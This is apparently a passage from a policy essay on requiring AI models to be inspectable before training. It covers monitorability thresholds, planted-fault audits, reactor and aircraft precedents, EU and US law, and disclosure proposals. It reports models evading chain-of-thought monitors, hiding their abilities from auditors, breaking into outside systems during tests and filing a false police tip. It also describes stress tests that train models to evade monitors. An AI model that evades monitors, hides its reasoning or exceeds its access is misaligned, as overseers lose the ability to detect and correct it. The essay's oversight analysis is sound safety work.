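| Records | An outsider can restore training at five randomly chosen points | Trial run first, then each month | Pause training until the system works |
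| Monitorability floor | At least 0.60, as in the form above | During reinforcement learning and before staff use | No staff use until a retest |
| Audit with planted faults | Auditors find 59 faults out of 59 and accuse none of 30 clean models | After training | Withdraw the claim that an audit would find such faults |

Each of Heron's 40 layers adds 86 to the depth, so one run through the stack adds 3,440. Two runs give 6,880, which is within the depth limit, but three give 10,320, which exceeds it. Since a looped model may work with more loops than its developer planned, the company also has to test the finished Heron with three and four runs per token on hard problems. If the results improve, the highest useful setting exceeds the limit. A software lock would keep the depth at 6,880, but anyone with the weights could remove it, so the company should still record an exception rather than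 a pass.

By the earlier arithmetic, a clean sample of 3,000 episodes checked against the rule on graders is good evidence that the leak rate is below 0.1%. But if Heron's training has 10 million episodes, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 leaked chains of thought. The sample can therefore support a claim in the safety case that leaks are rare, but not that there were none.

The company keeps the training records covered earlier, including document sources, batch order, the origin of generated data, grader inputs and scores, checkpoints and sampled transcripts. It also logs all internal use and notes in each log which tools and network access Heron had.

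Anthropic's experience shows why transcripts should be marked for internet access. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. It could correct its mistake only because it had kept the transcripts, and a reliable mark for internet access would have made the first search much easier.

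Suppose the monitor flags 150 of the 200 attempts that involve misbehaviour and clears 176 of the 200 innocent ones. The score is 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.66. The standard error, a measure of how much chance affects the score, is about 0.032. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a cautious lower estimate of 0.61, so Heron passes the monitorability floor. With only 100 attempts of each kind, the same rates would give a lower estimate of 0.59 and Heron would fail, so the threshold needs to specify a sample size.

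**The audit with planted faults.** An outside team gives copies of Heron one fault each, mixes them with clean copies, and asks auditors to say which copies have a fault and what it is. Suppose the auditors would really miss 5% of such faults. Their chance of finding all 59 would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

That is just under 5%, so if they find all 59, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With 58 faults the figure would be 5.1%, slightly too high. To support a miss rate below 1%, they would have to find 299 faults without a miss. The test includes clean copies because an auditor who called every model faulty would never miss a fault. If the auditors call none of 30 clean copies faulty, that supports a false-alarm rate below 10%.

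The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Fifty-nine audits of one faulty model would mostly measure how hard that one fault is to find. AuditBench's 56 models, for example, have only 14 different faults. If auditors found all 14, and each counted as one trial, the result would support a claim that the miss rate is below about 19%.

The result also applies only to faults like those planted. If the outside team picks faults at random from a list of biases, backdoors and hidden aims that it introduced by fine-tuning, the result covers only the faults on that list. A fault that developed slowly during reinforcement learning might leave fainter traces, and more trials with planted faults would not show whether auditors could find it.

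Today's tools would almost certainly fail this test. The best reported success rate on AuditBench is 59% per run. At that rate, five independent runs would find a given fault at least once 98.8% of the time, but real runs tend to miss the same faults, and each extra run produces more wrong guesses to check. Even auditors with a miss rate of 2% would find all 59 faults only 30% of the time. A test with 93 faults and one allowed miss would support the same conclusion about the miss rate and raise their chance of passing to 44%.

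The company might therefore know before training that Heron will probably fail the requirement. The requirement would still be useful, because it would stop the company from counting a clean audit as strong evidence in its safety case. The company would have to rely on other claims, for instance that Heron can't change important code without a person's approval.

### Could an early requirement fix the wrong method?

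Inspection methods change quickly. AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that people don't yet understand their limits well. Suppose that when sparse autoencoders looked like the best way to read activations, a developer had promised that its next model would score at least 0.85 on an automated test of how interpretable the features are. The partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested would also have passed, so the developer could have kept its promise and learned very little.

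A requirement is more useful if it states the property and leaves the choice of tool open, as in "auditors can find planted faults of these kinds within 200 hours." A requirement that "the developer will train a sparse autoencoder" would become outdated when somebody invented a better tool. British regulators took a similar approach when they replaced prescribed designs with goals.

Properties can also be too vague to test, as with a requirement that a model be transparent. And some requirements, such as the depth limit, have to specify parts of the design because they protect the conditions any tool needs to work. The depth limit is a substitute for the property the company cares about, which is that dangerous plans pass through readable text, and it can be wrong. DiffusionGemma has a high NLS depth by Redwood's rules, but researchers could read most of what passed between its rounds. Heron's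 requirement should therefore allow a deeper design if the company can recover hidden reasoning from trial models whose reasoning it already knows.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that very specific commitments may be inappropriate for more capable future systems, because people understand these systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. They see a safety case as a way to support a broader commitment, such as keeping risk acceptable, with whatever evidence suits the system. This is a good reason not to fix every test years ahead, but a weaker reason for delaying requirements on records and architecture, where waiting removes options.

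### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Any exact threshold is partly arbitrary. Nothing dangerous happens between a depth of 10,000 and one of 10,320. Experts disagree about acceptable depth by a factor of hundreds, and no experiment connects a monitorability score of 0.60 to a particular chance of harm. OpenAI's proposal for shared rules between AI companies would make monitorability the subject of the first safety check but leaves the threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

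Like a speed limit, an arbitrary threshold can still be useful if everyone knows it in advance, because the developer can't then choose it after seeing the score. Having two thresholds would make the exact value of each matter less. For instance, Heron's company could investigate any score below 0.68 and stop only below 0.60.

The greater danger is that a precise threshold makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Supporting a lower rate by trials alone would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. An audit with 59 faults can support one step of the argument, but the final claim about catastrophe also depends on judgements that no inspection threshold can replace.

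Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could prove wrong, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. These gaps are a serious objection to treating a passed threshold as proof of safety, but they are also a reason to write claims that can be proved wrong. Researchers are unlikely to settle on good measures until they have tried some and compared the results with later incidents.

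### When a measure becomes a target

Cotra also says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. When OpenAI's researchers put a chain-of-thought monitor into the reward, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought. If engineers trained Heron against the monitor that decides whether it passes, they could raise its score while making the test worthless.

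Banning such training isn't enough, because picking the checkpoint with the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true monitorability of 0.60, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard error of 0.032. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.66 on average, although that checkpoint is no more monitorable than the others. The company should choose a checkpoint using one set of tests and score it on another set that it hasn't used before.

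If Heron fails, its engineers may want to repair it by training. One method, from Anwar and colleagues, rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer and uses no labels or monitor. It also improved monitoring of models whose reasoning nobody had damaged. This method is safer than training against the test, but the company would still need a new test afterwards, since a score can rise for unintended reasons.

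The planted faults need the same protection, so the outside team should keep the list secret and change it between models. Otherwise auditors will learn to find the faults planted in earlier models rather than faults in general.

### When behavioural evidence is enough

The alternative that takes the least work is to skip inspection and test what the model does. This approach has had successes. METR's reviewers relied largely on the limits of the models' abilities, and on AuditBench, having the model continue plain text found more faults than any tool that looked at activations. If a model isn't capable of serious damage, a developer has little need to inspect its internal reasoning.

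For more capable models, the difficulty is scale. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks for Astra. If a model never misbehaved in that many tasks, the result would support a misbehavior rate below about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a model that did a billion such tasks a year could still misbehave about 55,000 times. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, but in AISI's auditing game, the blue team at first trusted a model that was hiding its abilities.

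Behavioural tests can't show whether the model would act differently in a situation that testers haven't thought of or can't create. Inspection can help answer that question, though its tools also miss things. A safety case should therefore ask for inspection where a claim depends on such situations and accept behavioural evidence elsewhere. For Heron, that might mean requiring good evidence from inspection about hidden aims, but only ordinary tests of whether its code works.

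### Planned revisions

A safety case goes out of date as people find new uses for a model and new ways to draw out its abilities. The example by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of better prompting and tools and for some additional training. Once the model goes beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case. Heron's company could also require a new case if, for example, the monitors miss an incident, someone discovers test material in the training data, or a new tool finds faults in a model that passed.

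Revision can also weaken a commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of Anthropic's self-imposed rules, objects that the company can change them at any time and that the new version broke promises people had relied on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that this version dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

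A company needs some way to correct a bad threshold, because it will end up ignoring one it can never change. It could keep most of that flexibility under a simple rule that applies a looser threshold only to models whose training hasn't started, but allows a stricter one to apply at once. The company would also publish the current model's result under the old threshold. Anthropic updated two thresholds between its previous risk report and the August one, including the threshold for automated AI research that METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed. When a threshold changes, readers need results under both versions to tell whether the risk changed or only the threshold did.

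### Who may grant an exception

Some exceptions will be reasonable, so it matters who decides whether to allow one. A monitor may break the day before a deadline, or a test may contain an error that makes every model fail. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

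Leaders can weigh safety against a company's other priorities and are accountable for the result, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. For Heron, the people who want to launch the model could ask for an exception but couldn't approve it. A board committee would decide after hearing from the outside assessor, and the company would publish the assessor's opinion and the reason for the decision. The company would also set an end date for every exception and name the claim that the safety case could no longer support.

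An end date does little to limit some exceptions. If the committee lets engineers use Heron for a week without full logging, the company loses a week of evidence. If it approves a deeper architecture before pretraining, the exception may last as long as the model does. That request therefore deserves the longest review, even though the committee receives it when there is no model to examine and nothing has gone wrong.

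## Duties to design for inspection

Heron's company chose its own requirements, and its board could waive any of them. Companies that build reactors and aircraft have less freedom, because American regulations require their designs to give inspectors access. Those rules are the clearest legal precedent for setting inspectability requirements before construction.

### Reactors and aircraft

Pipes, pumps and pressure vessels in a nuclear plant can crack or corrode over decades of use, so inspectors have to be able to reach them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.55a, in wording from the 1970s, requires components to "be designed and be provided with access" for examination during the plant's working life. Components must also meet requirements for an examination before the plant starts up, which gives later inspectors a baseline. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Codes and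 standards* (2012) makes the rule a condition of each construction permit, so a company accepts it before building starts.

Plants that already existed were harder to deal with. Under paragraph (g) of the rule, the operator of a plant whose construction permit dates from before 1971 doesn't have to rebuild it to add access, but must still carry out the inspections as far as is practical. If an examination is impractical, the operator can apply for relief, and the commission may require a different check instead.

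The inspection duties began to apply to old plants fairly quickly. In a letter about plants licensed before March 1976, the NRC said the revised rule would take effect at the start of each plant's next regular 40-month inspection period after 1 September 1976.

A similar split would suit AI. A new duty to keep logs or admit auditors could apply to existing models from their next scheduled review. A limit on hidden computation would apply only to models whose pretraining hasn't begun. Developers of older models would do whatever inspection their designs allow.

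The aircraft rule, 14 CFR 25.611, is broader. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to provide a means of inspecting the main structural elements and control systems. The full text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accessibility provisions*, also requires that means to be practicable for how often each item needs inspecting. A panel that takes a week to remove might be acceptable for a check every ten years, but not for a daily one. The helicopter equivalent, in the eCFR's *Inspection provisions*, requires a way to closely examine each part that needs recurring inspection.

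The aeroplane rule has an exception that could also work for AI. If direct viewing is impracticable, the manufacturer may use non-destructive aids, such as ultrasound, provided it shows that the inspection is effective and puts the procedure in the maintenance manual. An AI rule could require readable reasoning by default but allow a design with hidden reasoning if the developer first shows that another tool can recover the information that readable reasoning would have provided.

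### Where the comparison fails

A duty to provide access would achieve much less for a model than for a reactor. An engineer who opens a reactor's access panel knows what a crack looks like, but anyone with a model's weights already has access to every activation and usually can't tell what the activations mean. Inspectors also have established ways to measure cracks, whereas, as Cotra points out, there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

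Whoever designs an AI inspection has to allow for the inspection changing what the inspector sees. Reactor rules don't have to address this, because a crack is the same whether or not anyone is looking for it. A model, however, may behave differently when it recognises a test, and training can teach it to leave incriminating remarks out of its reasoning.

AI models are in some ways easier to regulate for inspection than nuclear reactors. An auditor can copy a model and run many experiments on the copy without shutting down the original. Developers also replace models within months or a few years, so a rule that applied only to new designs would soon cover most of the models in use. The NRC needed rules for old reactors because reactors run for decades.

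### Do late changes really cost more?

The reactor rule makes sense partly because moving a pipe is expensive once it is in place. Software engineers have long believed that late changes to software are expensive too. Much of this belief goes back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs to show that the cost of fixing a mistake rises steeply the longer it goes unfixed.

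In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation they found for the belief to that book or related work. They found only nine sources based on real project data, and could no longer get the underlying figures for many of the published claims. At one series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixing a defect after delivery of a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early, but they gave no raw data.

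The researchers then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Fixing problems in a later phase didn't take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing them soon after they arose. The researchers suggest that modern tools may have made existing code much easier to change than it was in the days of punch cards.

All 171 projects used the same development method, the Team Software Process, which came from the employer of two of the researchers. Teams that follow it may manage late changes unusually well, although the researchers regard it mainly as a better way of logging work. Older evidence suggests architecture may be an exception. On a million-line missile defence system, design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes to the code and tests. Boehm thought late fixes on that project took relatively little effort because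 its process removed architectural risks early.

Parts of an AI project are ordinary software, and a team can add logging or correct a test late without much trouble, as Menzies and colleagues' results would suggest. It would therefore be a mistake to justify early requirements for AI with a general law that late changes cost a hundred times more.

Nobody can edit weights the way a programmer edits code. The pretraining run in the earlier estimate of storage costs was priced at $8 million. If a trial model using 1% of the compute exposed a problem with the architecture, repeating the trial would cost about $80,000. If the same problem were found after the main run, repeating that run would cost another $8 million and cause months of delay. The ratio is again 100, but here it comes from the price of the run and applies only when the developer has to repeat it.

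Redwood Research says in its disclosure proposal that a company loses less by stopping work on a poorly monitorable architecture early in research. A commenter in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese means reasoning that isn't in human language) expects developers who would otherwise have to repeat a training run to settle for a half-measure, such as a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability. This is only a prediction, but such a fix could improve the monitorability score without restoring what the monitor needs.

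### European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to design for inspection. Its strictest design rules cover high-risk systems, which it defines mostly by purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether people qualify for credit.

| Provision | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market, covering the architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from, and test results |
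| Article 12 | Build in automatic logging of events |
| Article 13 | Design the system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, notice faults and stop it |

Articles 12 to 14 govern how a system is designed, so a developer can't meet them just by writing a report afterwards. Annex IV also affects early work, because a developer that never recorded its data sources or its reasons for design choices would struggle to document them at the end.

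Article 13 of the Act requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to make sense of the output, but the Act doesn't require anyone to be able to read a model's reasoning or explain its activations. A recruitment tool might meet this requirement with clear instructions, a confidence score and a list of known weaknesses, even if its network remained opaque.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

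Frontier language models come under other parts of the Act, and their developers can use a voluntary code of practice to comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers the models that pose the greatest risks. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers that sign the code have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safeguards and the findings of outside evaluators, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

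Random samples are useful because the developer can't pick the most flattering ones. But, as TNW points out, only inputs and outputs remain when a model stops reasoning in text. A developer could supply the five samples just as easily for a model whose reasoning is entirely hidden. Because OpenAI has signed the full code, European officials should be able to read about Astra's reduced monitorability, but this reporting duty alone wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from choosing the architecture.

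### American state laws

Three state laws cover the largest frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

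These duties cover disclosure and audit. They don't require a developer to build a model that an auditor can understand. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework never mentioned inspectability.

A voluntary promise could still become binding. If a company put a depth limit in its published framework, breaking the limit could break California law. The company could change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and explain any significant change within 30 days. This gives outsiders a reason to press companies to include inspectability requirements in their frameworks.

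O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI must not become more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. They cite a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Investigators need evidence to hold anyone accountable for an incident like this, and a law that only requires a report within 72 hours doesn't ensure that the evidence exists.

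### What the industry has proposed for itself

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommended four norms in January 2026. In its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*, it asks developers to:

- develop standard evaluations of monitorability and publish the results
- avoid training the chain of thought to look nice
- prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight
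- use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures

The third norm works like the exception in the aircraft rule, and it is the one a developer most clearly has to follow before pretraining. But the Forum qualifies the second and third norms with "all else equal" and says other considerations may override its recommendations. The Forum also doesn't state how much hidden computation is too much, so when the dispute over Astra began eight months later, neither side could point to a number in the norms that OpenAI had met or missed.

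The Forum doesn't recommend publishing chains of thought, because public attention could push developers to sanitise them. Showing them to a few qualified outsiders would create less of that pressure.

Davies and Guest presented *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The paper asked developers to give third parties access to the chain of thought and report four indicators. In a November update with the same title, Davies and Bearman (2026) extended the requested access to details of the architecture and counted access as a fifth indicator. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October.

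| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Disclosure by the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial at all three |
| Naturalness | An average rating, from 0 to 4, of how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the reasoning reflects the computation | Partial at all three |
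| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full at all three |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting every indicator is feasible, because at least one company has reported each. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, since uplift is the only indicator that any company has fully disclosed. Companies also use different tests, so even the uplift figures are hard to compare.

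Most of these indicators describe a model that already writes its reasoning. Before pretraining, outsiders could learn something only from the architecture details, which are also the hardest to obtain. The researchers scored 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative each was and how willingly companies might provide it. Access to the chain of thought scored 22 out of 25. Architecture details scored 17, with only 2 for companies' willingness to share them.

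The scoring also excluded information that is very important for an audit. Training pressure on the chain of thought got the top mark for informativeness but only 12 overall, because outsiders can't verify it and companies consider it highly sensitive. The accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI would have fallen into this category. Now that both companies are letting in outside assessors, more of this information might be verifiable than the score reflects.

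Publicity puts only weak pressure on developers. OpenAI disclosed a substantial decrease in Astra's monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Google DeepMind has since reported that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, although the model's reasoning remains legible. An essay by Shah and Dragan for the DeepMind Institute proposes a stronger standard. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, developers would have to demonstrate that any move away from the chain of thought doesn't reduce monitorability.

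Redwood's three-part proposal comes closer to a design requirement. It calls for independently verified depth figures, a published company policy on which architectures the company considers risky and what evidence would clear one, and disclosure of roughly how much research compute and staff the company devotes to such architectures. That disclosure could alert outsiders before a model is finished.

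Some of the evidence would come from stress tests in which a model tries to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. Testers would first simply instruct the model to evade the monitor, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to evade it. If the model learned to hide the side task after a few training steps, good results from the ordinary model would offer little reassurance. Redwood would also have outside experts run their own experiments, so that a company couldn't choose all the tests.

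### The monitorability tax and competition

A company that limits itself to inspectable designs may have to give up performance or spend more money, a burden called the monitorability tax. Delaney and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compare this burden on the developer with the benefit to society of keeping models monitorable.

The size of the tax affects what kind of agreement could work. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year while both keep their models' reasoning readable. If both stop doing so, each earns $7 billion, because incidents become more common and customers lose trust. If only one stops, the other's earnings fall to $4 billion.

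When the tax is large, a company that switches alone might earn $14 billion. Each company then does better by switching, whatever its rival does, so both switch and earn $7 billion. When the tax is small, a company that switches alone might earn only $9 billion. Neither then has a reason to switch first, and each only needs to know that the other hasn't switched. Disclosure could be enough when the tax is small, but a large tax would call for a rule with penalties.

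Delaney and colleagues consider three levels of coordination. Companies might hold to a voluntary agreement if the tax is low. If it is higher, a government could require readable reasoning in advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. An international agreement is needed if the tax is so high that a national rule would drive development abroad or leave domestic companies behind.

Nobody knows how much extra compute an inspectable design needs. The earlier estimates of the training compute saved by looped models ranged from 6.8% to 90%. If a design saves 18%, the ordinary one needs 1 / (1 − 0.18) = 1.22 times as much compute, which a company might accept for the sake of safety. At 90%, the ordinary design needs ten times as much, and a voluntary agreement would probably collapse. Looped models still do much of their reasoning in text, so these figures are a poor guide to designs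 that drop it entirely. In an informal 2025 poll of technical AI safety researchers, the median guess was that such designs would be about ten times as efficient by the time AI reached human level, but the answers varied enormously.

An agreement could also do harm if it failed after a few years. By then, companies would have much more computing power and could apply it all at once to designs they had been avoiding. Capabilities might jump just as monitoring got worse. This is a reason to work on methods for reading hidden reasoning while an agreement lasts.

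### Checking compliance without seeing the design

Companies have good reasons to keep architectures secret, so any agreement needs checks that reveal as little as possible. The table compares four.

| Check | What outsiders learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with staff and a channel for whistleblowers | Depth, as a multiple of a known open model's depth | A false account that no employee contradicts |
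| Access to raw reasoning | What the model writes | Reasoning that bypasses the text |
| Tests without a chain of thought | How much the model can do unseen | Whether architecture or training is responsible |
| A few embedded assessors who see the design | Whether the stated depth is right | Designs that the company doesn't show them |

Interviews with engineers can help verify a frontier model's depth, because many engineers work on the model and a company that lied about its depth would need all of them to stay quiet. Interviews can also take place before pretraining, when there is no model to test.

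Testing what a model can do without a chain of thought doesn't require trusting the company's account of its architecture. Redwood suggests comparing this ability with the model's overall ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Suppose that in earlier models, a 10-point overall gain usually came with a 6-point gain without a chain of thought. If a new design gains 5 points overall, the expected gain without a chain of thought is 3 points. An actual gain of 9 points would suggest that the new design had moved an unusual amount of reasoning out of the chain of thought, and would justify asking the company for more information.

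Showing the design to a few trusted people would be more direct, and companies have begun to consider it. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic would generally seek to share information about architectures with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks. Google DeepMind may share raw chains of thought to help establish the limits of a model's hidden abilities, if doing so is proportionate to a specific purpose. Both companies can still refuse, so a regulator who wanted every new architecture checked would have to require them to share it.
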